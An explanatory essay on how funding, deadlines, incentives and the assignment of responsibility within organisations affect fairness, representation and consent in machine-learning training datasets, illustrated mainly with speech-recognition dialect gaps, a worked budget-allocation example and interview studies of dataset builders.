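# How organisations and their governance shape fairness, representation and consent in machine-learning training data

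## What dataset builders decide about fairness, representation and consent

Training data is the text, images, speech or records from which a machine-learning model learns. To build a speech recogniser, for example, developers give a program many hours of recordings with matching transcripts, and the program adjusts its own settings until its output comes close to the transcripts. It then works best on the kinds of speech most common in the recordings. The people who choose the recordings therefore do much to determine, intentionally or not, who can use the product.

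Dataset builders are the people who plan, collect, label, filter or maintain training data. Some of their choices are equity-related decisions, which affect fairness between groups, the range of people in the data, or whether those people agreed to its use. Other choices, such as the file format, are only technical. Budgets, job descriptions, contracts, internal reviews and laws usually limit the options builders have when making equity-related decisions.

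Speech recognition is a well-studied case. Engineers score it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances. The error rate for speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, was roughly double that for white speakers. Newer systems have not reliably closed gaps of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English, much of it from second-language speakers. The gap between standard and minority accents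 narrowed significantly on only two of the eight.

### One dataset from request to release

Dataset work is usually divided into stages proposed by Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020). They adapted the stages from the software life cycle: requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance. Each stage has a named owner, and work returns to an earlier stage when an assumption fails. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) notes that in a small project a few people may fill every role.

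A company might want a voice assistant to understand customers who speak several American dialects. At the requirements stage, it states what the data is for and whom the product must serve. To address equity, it must decide which dialects count and what result is good enough for each. An average error rate can hide poor results for one dialect. If nine-tenths of the test speech is in the mainstream dialect, with a word error rate of 6%, and one-tenth is in African American English, with a rate of 40%, the average is 9.4%, which meets a target of 10%.

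At the design stage, the team turns the requirement into categories and sources. It must decide, for example, whether to treat African American English as one category or several. Linguists' main collection of it separates recordings from eight places and periods, including Atlanta, Detroit and a small town in North Carolina. The team must also choose between using existing speech and recording its own. According to Howard University, which built a 600-hour dataset of African American English with Google, natural speech is scarce in existing device logs because many Black users have learned to change their voices when they talk to a device.

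During implementation, which covers collection and labelling, dataset builders deal directly with speakers and decide how to recruit them, what to ask permission for and what to pay. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a 3,000-hour dataset of seven South African languages. The project recruited applicants through digital campaigns, community outreach and universities. Those who passed a short voice test and an identity check signed a consent contract and recorded about an hour each at home, in sessions of at most 20 minutes. Language teams then reviewed the recordings, and trained annotators transcribed those that passed.

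Decisions about how to transcribe speech also affect fairness. A speaker of African American English may say "She happy", and a transcriber who adds "is" trains the system to treat the speaker's grammar as an error. The Howard recordings went to a Black-owned transcription company, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025).

At the evaluation stage, which Hutchinson and colleagues call testing, the team cleans the data and checks it against the requirements. Cleaning can undo the recruiters' work. Mojarad and Tang note that in text collections, common quality filters remove African American English more often than mainstream English, and the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of documents to begin with. The team also decides whether to report results for each dialect or only the average.

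Maintenance covers release, correction and control over later use. Howard kept ownership of its dataset and control over licensing, gave Google the right to use it in products, and offered the first release only to historically Black colleges and universities. Marivate and colleagues chose an open licence that allows any use, including commercial use, if users credit the source. They added a statement against voice cloning, but it probably isn't binding because the licence bars extra legal restrictions.

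### Three aims that can pull apart

Representation concerns who is in the data and in what numbers. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that the word has carried several meanings since statisticians began to argue about samples in the 1890s. Suppose a builder can afford 1,000 speakers, and one in eight future users speaks African American English. A sample that matches the user population would include 125 such speakers, equal counts for two dialects would require 500, and a coverage rule would set only a minimum, perhaps 200. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) finds that equal counts protect better against skewed results than coverage does but are harder to achieve. Coverage deliberately departs from population shares, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) describes it as often preferred where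 fairness is one of the aims.

No sample can match the population on every variable at once. *Swivuriso* covers its languages well, with about 500 hours for each of five and 250 for each of two others, but it contains little speech from older people. In the published breakdown, speakers aged 60 or over account for 1,795 of some 483,000 clips, under 0.4%, and three of the languages have no clips from that age group. Recruitment through digital campaigns and universities probably explains part of this gap.

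Fairness is broader than representation because it concerns how a dataset, and the work of making it, affect people of different groups. For the voice assistant, one plausible measure is an equal word error rate across dialects. Better representation helps with that but does not guarantee it. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 study of Irish in which training data balanced by dialect still gave unequal results. They found similar evidence when they ran five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers and measured the effect of dialect features such as the dropped "is". Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the increase in errors linked to each feature did not consistently shrink.

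*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) defines informed consent for data as an agreement between whoever processes the data and the person it describes, which allows collection and use while guaranteeing that person some control. A profile that is public by default does not meet this standard. By the same reasoning, someone who posts a video for friends has not agreed to its use in training a speech recogniser.

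Some definitions combine these concerns. *Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines data equity in language technology as datasets that are representative, accurate in context, and produced jointly with others in ways that reduce inequities for marginalised groups. This is a reasonable ideal, but in practice a builder can often improve one of these qualities by giving up another.

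The best-known case is IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset assembled to widen representation. IBM built it from openly licensed photographs on Flickr. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) point out in *Saving Face* that neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. They add that such violations fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, because dataset builders seek out those groups' data to fill gaps. The same people may then face more surveillance from a system that recognises them better. Cunningham and colleagues adopt the term "diversity-washing" for using apparent diversity to cover missing consent or unequal power.

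Dataset builders who do not seek consent usually have a justification. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that research ethics rules tend to class public data as "minimal risk", so face and body images often enter datasets without anyone asking the people shown. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image dataset drawn from public web collections, reports an audit of a random sample of five million images for demographic skew. Its builders did not seek consent, and they held no formal ethics review because the images were already public. People in the dataset can request removal from later versions, but only if they know they are in it.

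The conflict over consent is sharper for larger datasets. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a Nigerian speech translation dataset, more than 250 speakers gave informed consent and each received $15 for about 250 sentences, a total that a modest grant could cover. But a dataset builder who took part in the study *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) said that for face images "on a billion scale" there is no way to identify each person and ask. The study gives the fullest account of how builders experience these trade-offs.

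### What thirty builders reported

Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people for 45 to 60 minutes each between November 2023 and March 2024. All of them had built at least one dataset with fairness as an aim. The team contacted 204 people, starting with creators of public datasets; 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. Of the 30 participants, 23 worked at universities and only four in industry; 19 were in North America and eight in Europe. Sony funded the study and employed several of its authors, but only the team members from Arizona State University recruited and interviewed participants, and they removed names and institutions before sharing transcripts.

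Interviews like these can show how builders experience a constraint and what they do about it, but not how common the constraint is. Four participants described weighing fairness against usefulness when they set a dataset's scope, but this does not mean that 13% of all builders do so. The study also did not compare projects with and without extra money, so it cannot show what would happen if a funder doubled the budget. It includes no one who wanted to build a fair dataset but never managed to. The wider field has the same weakness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

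Zhao and colleagues drew three dimensions of fairness from their interview participants' own definitions. Composition is what the dataset contains, and it is fair when the people or things in it are diverse. Process is how people make the dataset, and fairness here includes decent pay for data subjects and data workers (the people who collect, label or check data), and recognition for the builders. Release is how they share it, and here participants valued transparency and open access.

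This scheme has no separate dimension for consent. Consent fits most naturally under process, but it also affects release, where it can conflict with openness. Howard's first release, for example, falls short of open access because Howard restricted it to protect the community that supplied the speech.

The study also sorts the pressures on builders into five nested levels, each of which can act at any stage of the work.

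| Level | What it covers | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The outlook of builders, data subjects and data workers | Assumptions that builders "don't really realize" they hold |
| Discipline | The norms of machine-learning research | Little credit for datasets; guidance that builders had never come across |
| Organisation | Money, time and priorities of the employer | Too little funding; fairness as marketing, or "ethics washing" |
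| Regulation | Laws and policies on data | A clinical dataset that French privacy law kept from release |
| Society and politics | Shifting ideas of fairness; unequal power | Western categories that fit South Asia badly |

Factors at several levels can affect a single choice. One participant wanted people of varied backgrounds to label hate speech, because political views affect what a person marks as hateful. But the law in some countries may forbid asking about those backgrounds, and vendors, the companies that supply data or data workers, may refuse to reveal them. Specialist labellers are also expensive. Another participant offered $75 to $100 an hour for medical experts and still struggled to find them.

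### Who builds datasets, and for what reward

AI laboratories compete on benchmarks, the shared tests used to rank models. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports for the speech systems they studied took any account of accent diversity. A laboratory that neglects minority accents therefore loses little in the rankings. For text models, laboratories increasingly automate the production of training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models now generate many of the examples used to train other models to follow instructions, which makes it harder to say whose words the data is based on and who could have consented.

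A product company answers to paying customers. One industry participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues described clients who saw no reason to care about "that last 1%" of users when the product worked for the other 99%. But a company gains when more people can use what it sells, so it can also have an incentive to include underserved users. Heldreth (2023), Google's research lead on the Howard project, presented the project in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* as a way to improve speech technology.

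Vendors are paid to deliver what a client orders, so fair treatment of data workers affects their earnings only to the extent that the client specifies it and can check it. But participants said that vendors kept exact pay confidential.

University researchers need publications, but Hutchinson and colleagues observed in 2020 that papers devoted solely to datasets rarely got through review at the leading conferences. Four years later, a participant still called data "a second-class citizen" in the field. NeurIPS, one of those conferences, has made some room for this work by opening a track for datasets and benchmarks, where Zhao and colleagues published their study.

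Community groups start by considering the people represented in the data. Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, builds datasets on online abuse and hate speech. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how a researcher worked alongside Tattle's staff from April to December 2024 and helped them write principles for paying contributors and governing the datasets. Such arrangements are still unusual. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the research, describes community consent and shared governance as underdeveloped even where representation is improving.

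Many projects involve several of these organisations. For *Swivuriso*, the University of Pretoria worked with a commercial vendor, Way With Words, using a grant from the Gates Foundation and a gift from Meta.

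## Setting the budget, the deadline and the target

A dataset starts when a product manager, client or foundation agrees to pay for it. The funder usually sets the budget, the deadline and the result that will count as success before collection begins. However well the collectors work, they cannot hire recruiters the budget does not cover, or spend months winning a community's trust when the deadline is six weeks away.

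When money or time runs short, teams tend to drop first the goals that have neither set aside for them. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 creators of widely cited datasets in 2022, most of them at universities and non-profit organisations. One had helped make a set of videos of people assembling IKEA furniture and had wanted a balance of men and women. The team was short of time and money and did not want to throw away recordings, so it kept them all and ended up with too many men.

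### What an hour of data costs

Recording people from small or poorly connected groups usually costs more, because recruiters have to contact more people to find each speaker and someone must translate the instructions and the consent form. Zhao and colleagues interviewed a dataset builder who wanted images from remote regions and said the project might first have to give people smartphones, then hire more staff there. Another interviewee spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow automated collection.

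Such costs look worse when compared with those of using free data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) observe in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that free public collections, including text and images gathered from the web, hold down the price anyone can charge for data. A builder who asks permission and pays speakers therefore competes with material that costs almost nothing per item. A participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues conceded that scraping the web might be the most efficient method, and called the ethical collection of diverse data "really hard and really expensive".

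A buyer also has to choose between licensing an existing archive and paying for new data made to order, typically at an hourly rate plus a fee for the company that organises the work. Ordering new data allows direct payment to the people who produce it, but licensing often does not. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators, while the other 17 paid intermediaries, such as Reddit instead of the people who wrote its posts. A funder who chooses an archive has often decided who gets paid before the dataset team meets.

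Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found video footage selling for $1 to $4 a minute ($60 to $240 an hour), but they list no prices by demographic group. The premium for rare groups is therefore hard to know, so the prices in the following example are invented.

### What an average target buys

Suppose a company wants speech from two groups of customers. Group A makes up 95% of users and costs $50 an hour to record. Group B makes up 5% and costs $150. The budget is $100,000, and each group's error rate depends only on the number of hours, *n*, recorded from that group:

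error = 0.4 × *n*^(−0.3)

On this curve, the error rate is 10.0% with 100 hours and 8.2% with 200. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowers it only from 5.0% to 4.1%, so each early hour reduces the error rate far more than a later one. The exponent is realistic, as *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports −0.299 for two kinds of speech recogniser trained on portions of an 11,940-hour dataset, although it counts wrong characters rather than wrong words.

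A manager who must minimise the average error should spend each dollar on whichever group gives the larger fall in that average. The best split is the point at which one more dollar achieves the same for either group. With *a* hours from A and *b* hours from B, that condition is:

(0.95 ÷ 50) × *a*^(−1.3) = (0.05 ÷ 150) × *b*^(−1.3)

Rearranging gives (*a* ÷ *b*)^1.3 = 57, so the company should buy about 22.4 hours of A for every hour of B. The budget requires 50*a* + 150*b* = 100,000, which yields about 1,764 hours of A and 79 of B.

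Suppose instead that the company allows no group's error to exceed 8%. For B, 0.4 × *b*^(−0.3) must equal 0.08, so *b*^0.3 = 5 and *b* is about 214 hours. Those hours cost roughly $32,000, and the remaining $68,000 buys 1,359 hours of A. If the company had to buy equal hours from each group, one hour of each would cost $200 and the budget would buy 500 hours of each.

| Rule | Hours of A | Hours of B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
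|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 1,764 | 79 | 4.2% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| No group above 8% | 1,359 | 214 | 4.6% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Equal hours | 500 | 500 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The 8% limit raises group A's error by about a third of a percentage point and lowers group B's by nearly three. Giving both groups equal hours lowers B's error further but raises A's by much more than the limit does, so a limit on the worst error looks like the better rule in this case.

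The average is almost the same in the first two rows, so a manager who sees only that figure could not tell which split the team had chosen. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, found the same pattern in experiments on five datasets, including skin images and book reviews. Average error changed little across a wide middle range of splits, while the error for each group could change considerably.

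They also proved that if groups have the same learning curve and their data costs the same, minimising average error gives small groups a larger share of the data than their share of users, because the first hours of data reduce error the most. If B's data also cost $50 an hour, B would receive about 188 of 2,000 hours, which is 9.4% of the data for 5% of the users. Its error would be 8.3%, still about twice A's. At $150 an hour, B's share of the data drops to 4.3%. On this curve, B's share of the data falls below its share of users once its hours cost more than about 2.4 times as much as A's.

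Group size also affects how much data is bought. If B made up 1% of users instead of 5%, minimising average error would mean buying only 24 hours of its speech. B's error would rise to 15.4%, yet the average would improve to 4.2%. A participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues described having to fight clients who dismiss the "last 1%" of users, but that dismissal is a sensible response to an average. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) quotes a practitioner in industrial automation who said that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average".

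A target can also affect what a team removes from its data. The builders of C4, a large collection of web text, removed pages that contained words from a public list of obscenities. One of them told Orr and Crawford that the filter was "very poor and boneheaded" for its purpose. It disproportionately removed health material for LGBTQ people and text in marginalised English dialects. The team accepted the filter because the goal was a good score on standard tests, which rarely mention sex.

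### What the example leaves out

The formula assumes that training on speech from A does not improve the system's accuracy on B. Rolf and colleagues add a term for the total amount of data because groups often share patterns, though how much they share varies widely. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on datasets of fixed size in which one group's share varied from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this further training included any of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the training included none of them. Their explanation is that balance matters most where the original model already represents the groups as distinct. A model may well represent a dialect with its own grammar this way, but a team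 would have to test it.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* describes a level of error that extra data cannot reduce, partly because of wrong labels. If transcribers "correct" group B's grammar, another hundred hours of speech transcribed the same way will repeat the mistake. Model size also limits how much extra data helps. In that study, one small speech model stopped improving at around 170 hours, and a model about three and a half times its size stopped at around 860. *OWLS* (2025), a study of multilingual speech models, fits word error rate to model size and computing power, so the budget has to be split between recording and larger machines.

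A planner also doesn't know the curves in advance. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot study with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used the results to choose a split for a larger dataset. On average, this protected the worse-served genre better than equal or proportional shares did, without raising overall error. But across ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre in the largest dataset ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A small pilot can show that a group needs more data, but its estimate of exactly how much is unreliable.

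Some data cannot be bought at any price. A product owner who analyses car crashes told Gopinath and colleagues that the worst collisions destroy the recording equipment, so a company can study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on most of the fatal ones.

The most serious omission concerns consent. The $150 for an hour of B's speech includes the cost of explaining the project, obtaining agreement and paying people properly. A team that cut the price to $100 by skipping some of this could buy more hours, and almost every error rate in the table would fall. Decent treatment of speakers enters the calculation only as an expense, so the brief has to state it as a condition before anyone starts to optimise.

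### Credit, deadlines and upkeep

The best-known evidence on the low status of data work comes from interviews held more than six years ago. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States and 14 were in East and West Africa. They built systems for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and farming. The team used "data cascade" to mean a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and grows as work proceeds. In one case, developers trained models for eye disease on clean images, and the models failed in clinics when specks of dust appeared in the pictures. Some cascades took two or three years to surface.

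Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more on a single project. Sambasivan and colleagues blamed incentives for much of this. Papers about models led to jobs and prestige, while clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data. Some practitioners tuned their models to look impressive in demonstrations. For 32.1% of the sample, a cascade began with conflicting rewards, often because nurses or patrollers had to collect data on top of their ordinary work. A community health worker in India told one founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the data.

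The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and personal contacts, so these percentages are not a failure rate for the industry. The study concerned data quality in general, but some cases involved fairness. For example, the developer of a writing tool for students had not considered how it would affect low-income students or those with different styles of English.

Later work suggests that the status of data work has changed little, although no one has repeated the 2020 interviews in a way that would show a trend. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), which examines outsourced labelling in India, describes a field that celebrates algorithms while its demand for cheap data grows. Most of the dataset creators Orr and Crawford interviewed worked in very small teams. *Insights from Publishing Open Data in Industry-Academia Collaboration* (2025) reports that when people who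 had released datasets named their main achievement, the most common answer was a peer-reviewed publication, so it seems that data still earns credit largely through papers. In 2026, participants told Gopinath and colleagues that faults in data continue to spread into finished systems even at companies with mature methods, though nine of the 16 participants worked in the car industry or on other safety-critical systems.

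Researchers in several fields are asking for changes to how research is rewarded. *The Cambridge Report on Database Research* (2025) calls for incentives that credit datasets and software as well as papers. *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026), which deals with Latin America, argues that universities should count datasets towards promotion and that funders should require datasets to be published. Such proposals are weaker evidence than interviews, but they suggest that the problem persists.

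Data has become valuable. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list an agreement between News Corp and OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. That money goes to the owner of an archive and does little for a researcher who spends a year finding speakers of an under-recorded dialect.

Deadlines make slow work harder. Dataset creators in Orr and Crawford's study mentioned conference submission dates, pressure from funders, corporate schedules and the fear that a rival was building the same thing. Short employment contracts probably have a similar effect. A researcher hired for 12 months could not finish two years of manual collection, and would be looking for the next job with nothing published. This is an inference from what creators say about deadlines, and contract length deserves its own study.

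Funders who pay for a dataset's creation rarely pay for its upkeep. One participant told Zhao and colleagues that no university or company wants to spend millions more every year on maintenance. Without maintenance, a dataset can lose the balance between groups that a team paid for. Many datasets consist of links to images or posts, and when links stop working, some groups may lose more items than others. Items from rare groups also cost more to replace, for the same reasons they cost more to collect.

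Builders gain little personally from these repairs. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) warns that credit can disappear after a single release, and proposes treating maintenance and failure reports as citable contributions. At Common Crawl, which publishes huge collections of web pages, the only person with the technical skill to produce the dataset told Orr and Crawford that he took on only tasks he could finish quickly. He worked on improving the next release while people kept using the old ones.

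### Whether fairness pays

A manager who wants more money for group B will often argue that fairness is good business, and there is some evidence for this. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit exposed high error rates for some groups in commercial systems that guess gender from photographs. Rolf and colleagues note that companies responded by collecting more data from those groups, and that overall accuracy often rose too. But the companies acted after outside researchers had embarrassed them, so the episode is weak evidence of what customer demand alone would have achieved.

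Competition can favour the less fair product. *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019) models two firms whose market shares depend on their relative error rates, with an exponent for how strongly customers react to a difference. Suppose a similar rule applies to groups A and B, and each firm has $100,000. One firm minimises average error, and the other keeps every group's error below 8%. If customers divide in inverse proportion to error, the second firm wins 57% of group B but 48% of the much larger group A, which gives it 48.5% of the market. If customers react more strongly, with an exponent of four, its share falls to 44%.

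The result changes if the firm funds fairness with new money. Keeping all 1,764 hours of A and raising B to 214 hours costs about $20,300 more. If customers react in the milder way, the firm would then hold 50.4% of the market. In a market of a million customers worth $10 each, it would gain about 3,700 customers and $37,000, which covers the extra cost. In a market of 100,000 such customers, it would gain only $3,700, which does not cover the cost, even though group B's error rate is the same in both markets.

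Even this assumes that people notice errors and can leave. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) similarly assumes in its model that users choose a provider who is accurate for them, and acknowledges that this fits only some markets. Employees cannot switch when their company chose the software, nor can loan applicants when their bank uses it to assess them. In such cases the paying customer is the company or bank, which may be content with a product that works for 99% of people.

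Several participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues thought commercial support for fairness was shallow. One said big companies take up responsible AI for marketing and then move on when "a new shiny thing comes down the road". This is ethics washing, which means advertising a commitment to ethics that does not change what the organisation does.

The objection that the business case for inclusion lasts only while inclusion is profitable seems right. The business case also does little for consent, which raises costs without making the product more accurate. Still, it would be foolish not to use it where the figures support it, since some clients will listen to nothing else. A team that wins money this way should have the 8% limit written into the product's requirements at the same time, so that a later manager would have to remove it openly and could not simply let the funding lapse.

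### Warning signs in a project brief

Suppose a brief specifies 1,800 hours of everyday speech by the end of September for $90,000, with an overall error rate below 5% and "diverse speakers where possible". Almost every one of these terms disadvantages group B, although the brief looks reasonable.

The budget covers 1,800 hours at $50 each, which is the price for group A. An hour from group B costs three times as much, so each one reduces the total the team can collect by two hours. A collector who wants to meet the 1,800-hour target will avoid B altogether.

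The accuracy goal does not prevent a large gap in error rates between groups. The product could pass with an error rate of 4.2% for group A and 19% for group B. The phrase "where possible" does not specify a group or a minimum, and nobody has to report a shortfall.

Whoever sets the deadline should also ask how long it will take to reach the group that is hardest to recruit. If the team plans to record the speakers who are easiest to recruit first, any delay will reduce the time left for group B, and by then the team will have a large set of recordings that it does not want to discard.

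The brief does not mention October, and it sets aside no money to correct transcripts, replace lost files or delete the recordings of a speaker who withdraws. The consent form may promise that people can change their minds, but nobody will be responsible for acting on their requests.

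## Deciding whose job fairness is

Suppose the company in the earlier budget example has accepted the rule that no group's error rate may exceed 8%. Two weeks before the deadline, the team has recorded only 120 of the 214 hours it needs of group B's speech. On the same learning curve, group B's error rate would be about 9.5%. Recording the missing 94 hours would cost $14,100 and delay the project. To meet the rule, the company needs someone to notice the shortfall and someone with enough authority to find the money and move the deadline.

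A company can expect every dataset builder to work on fairness, or rely on employees who take it up voluntarily. It can also employ a responsible AI team, whose staff look for harms from the company's AI systems, including unfairness, and try to reduce them. The team may only advise product managers, or it may have the power to stop a release.

| Who is responsible | What speaks for it | How the missing 94 hours may slip through |
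|---|---|---|
| Every dataset builder | Builders see the recordings first and make most of the small decisions | Each person assumes that a colleague has reported the gap |
| A volunteer advocate | It costs little and can start at once | The advocate objects, and a manager with a deadline declines to act |
| A team that advises | Its staff have expertise and paid time | The team reports 9.5%, and the product manager releases anyway |
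| A team that can block | It can enforce the limit against a deadline | The team never tests group B separately, or an executive overrules it |

### When everyone is responsible

Many decisions that affect fairness are too small to reach a specialist. In Orr and Crawford's study, a team making a dataset of furniture-assembly videos decided for itself to keep every recording, which left too many men in the dataset. A reviewer of the finished dataset would have arrived after the team had spent its money. This is a good reason to make dataset builders responsible for fairness, but doing so works only if they regard it as part of their job.

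Cunningham and colleagues asked people who make text and speech datasets in the United States about this. In late 2023 they ran a 27-question online questionnaire and analysed 47 responses. The respondents included researchers, scientists and engineers. Their average age was 29, and about half described their expertise as intermediate. In March 2024, five of them joined a 90-minute focus group to discuss the results.

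Of the 47 respondents, 36 had collected or labelled training data, but only 11 (23.4%) had experience of mitigating bias in it. In response to an open question about how they strove for diverse representation in the datasets they curated, nine described their efforts, while 28 indicated that this was not applicable to their role or not a considerable factor. Yet 36 respondents (76.6%) rated it important or very important for data science teams to build systems that accurately represent users' experiences.

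If everyone answered both questions, at least 17 people thought accurate representation was an important duty of data science teams, yet looking for diverse data played little or no part in their own work. This is because 36 and 28 add up to 17 more than the number of respondents. The wording may explain some of this overlap, because the question about importance concerned "data science teams" and it is easy to agree that a team has a duty.

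Respondents also ranked six groups by their responsibility for preventing discriminatory AI. They put governments at the top and technology companies and data scientists at the bottom. But 28 of the 47 had little or no familiarity with the protections against algorithmic discrimination that their own government had proposed in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document the White House published in 2022.

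The focus group offered some organisational reasons. A language engineer said that finding bias could cost an employer money and damage its reputation. She also mentioned short contracts that do not meet workers' basic needs. In about two years as a labeller, she had found that deadlines made speed matter more than quality. Another comment was that a company first looks at how to produce "the most data for the least cost".

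This account relies largely on five people, two of them academics and one an economic planner. The researchers chose them from 35 volunteers because their survey answers were interesting and detailed. The researchers also asked the group to explain why only 6% of respondents had experience of mitigating bias, but the published figure is 23.4%, so the participants may have been explaining a gap much larger than the real one.

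The survey's recruiters drew on networks concerned with fairness and equity, so the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most people in their field. The 23.4% comes from a checklist, and someone who had spent months recruiting dialect speakers might have ticked only "data collection". The figure of 28 combines people who could not choose their data with people who did not consider diversity important. A new job description might help the first group but would do little for the second.

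Some of the published percentages don't match a whole number of respondents. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that 83.98% thought it at least fairly feasible to involve outside communities in labelling, but 39 of the 47 respondents would be 82.98% and 40 would be 85.11%. This looks like a typing error, and the main results do match whole numbers of respondents.

Interviews suggest that practitioners set aside good intentions about fairness when a project comes under pressure. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners, mostly engineers and researchers, about projects in 23 countries. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. These counts are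 approximate because the study places at least two people in two categories each.

Only four of the 26 practitioners described managers or other leaders helping to interpret fairness requirements, and ten said their organisations kept no official record of these requirements. One participant had never faced a trade-off involving fairness because the project had no fairness requirements. Another believed that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, which is the same mistake as judging a speech recogniser's fairness by its average error rate.

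One data science manager had planning templates that prompted discussion of fairness, written summaries of results by gender, age and region, and software for measuring gaps between groups. The manager still said that fairness would be "deprioritized" unless someone explicitly framed it as a product requirement.

Product managers are in a good position to write such a requirement, but some assume colleagues are already handling the work. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports this belief mainly at larger, more specialised organisations. One product manager described the number of teams involved before a launch and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) had already described responsible AI work being overlooked where people were unsure of their roles.

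Individual responsibility for fairness seems to work better when the person responsible has some authority. Two of the practitioners who told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness came first also said they would extend a deadline to protect it. A data collector who is 94 hours short usually cannot extend the deadline or approve another $14,100.

### Relying on a volunteer

Fairness work in a company often begins with an employee who takes it up without being asked. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses "champion" both for these self-motivated advocates and for people with a formal role and training, and notes that Microsoft uses it as a role title. A champion inside the team knows the product and can raise a problem long before any formal review. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness testing, where it happened, often depended on such people or followed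 a public incident, and some of it grew out of "water cooler conversations".

In some companies, one determined person can be enough to make fairness a priority. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) found that this had worked where the person was powerful, the company was hierarchical, or the company was small and its leaders agreed about their mission. A chief executive who wants group B's recordings can order them, whereas a junior engineer in a large company has to persuade several managers, each with a different budget.

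That engineer also takes a personal risk. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes companies that judge employees by their contribution to a "North Star" metric, a single figure that the whole company is trying to raise. If that figure is the number of active users, a month spent improving the product for 5% of them may look wasted. Constant reorganisations also disrupted AI ethics work. Some interviewees were nervous about the researchers recording or quoting them, especially those still working in the industry. One, who had started the AI ethics work at a company he later left, described the pressure on people who have to "deliver the bad news to teams".

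*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis by Malone-Gawu (2025), is based on interviews with AI practitioners in North America. Several spoke of "ethical fatigue", the strain of repeatedly defending a principle that colleagues treat as impractical or unprofitable. One was "tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are a company's measures of performance). The thesis mostly gives its sample as nine people, but one table lists ten and another passage mentions eleven. With so few participants, it is good evidence that the strain exists but can't reliably show how common it is.

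A volunteer may also make the problem harder for managers to see. If an engineer spends evenings correcting transcripts of group B's speech, the dataset improves and the budget appears sufficient. When the engineer leaves, the next project starts with the same budget and nobody to do the extra work. This is an inference, but it fits the complaints about fatigue and turnover.

### Whether a diverse team changes the data

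Another common proposal is to hire more people from the groups often neglected in the data. One sensible argument for this is that someone who grew up speaking African American English is less likely to "correct" the sentence "She happy", and more likely to notice that a list of dialects leaves one out. One of Malone-Gawu's participants said that nobody can design for fairness "if everyone in the room thinks the same way".

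In the survey by Cunningham and colleagues, 96% of practitioners thought that the demographic background of the people who work on a dataset can affect the result. Respondents could have said yes on the basis of a single example they remembered, and they were not asked how large the effect is or whether it makes the data fairer.

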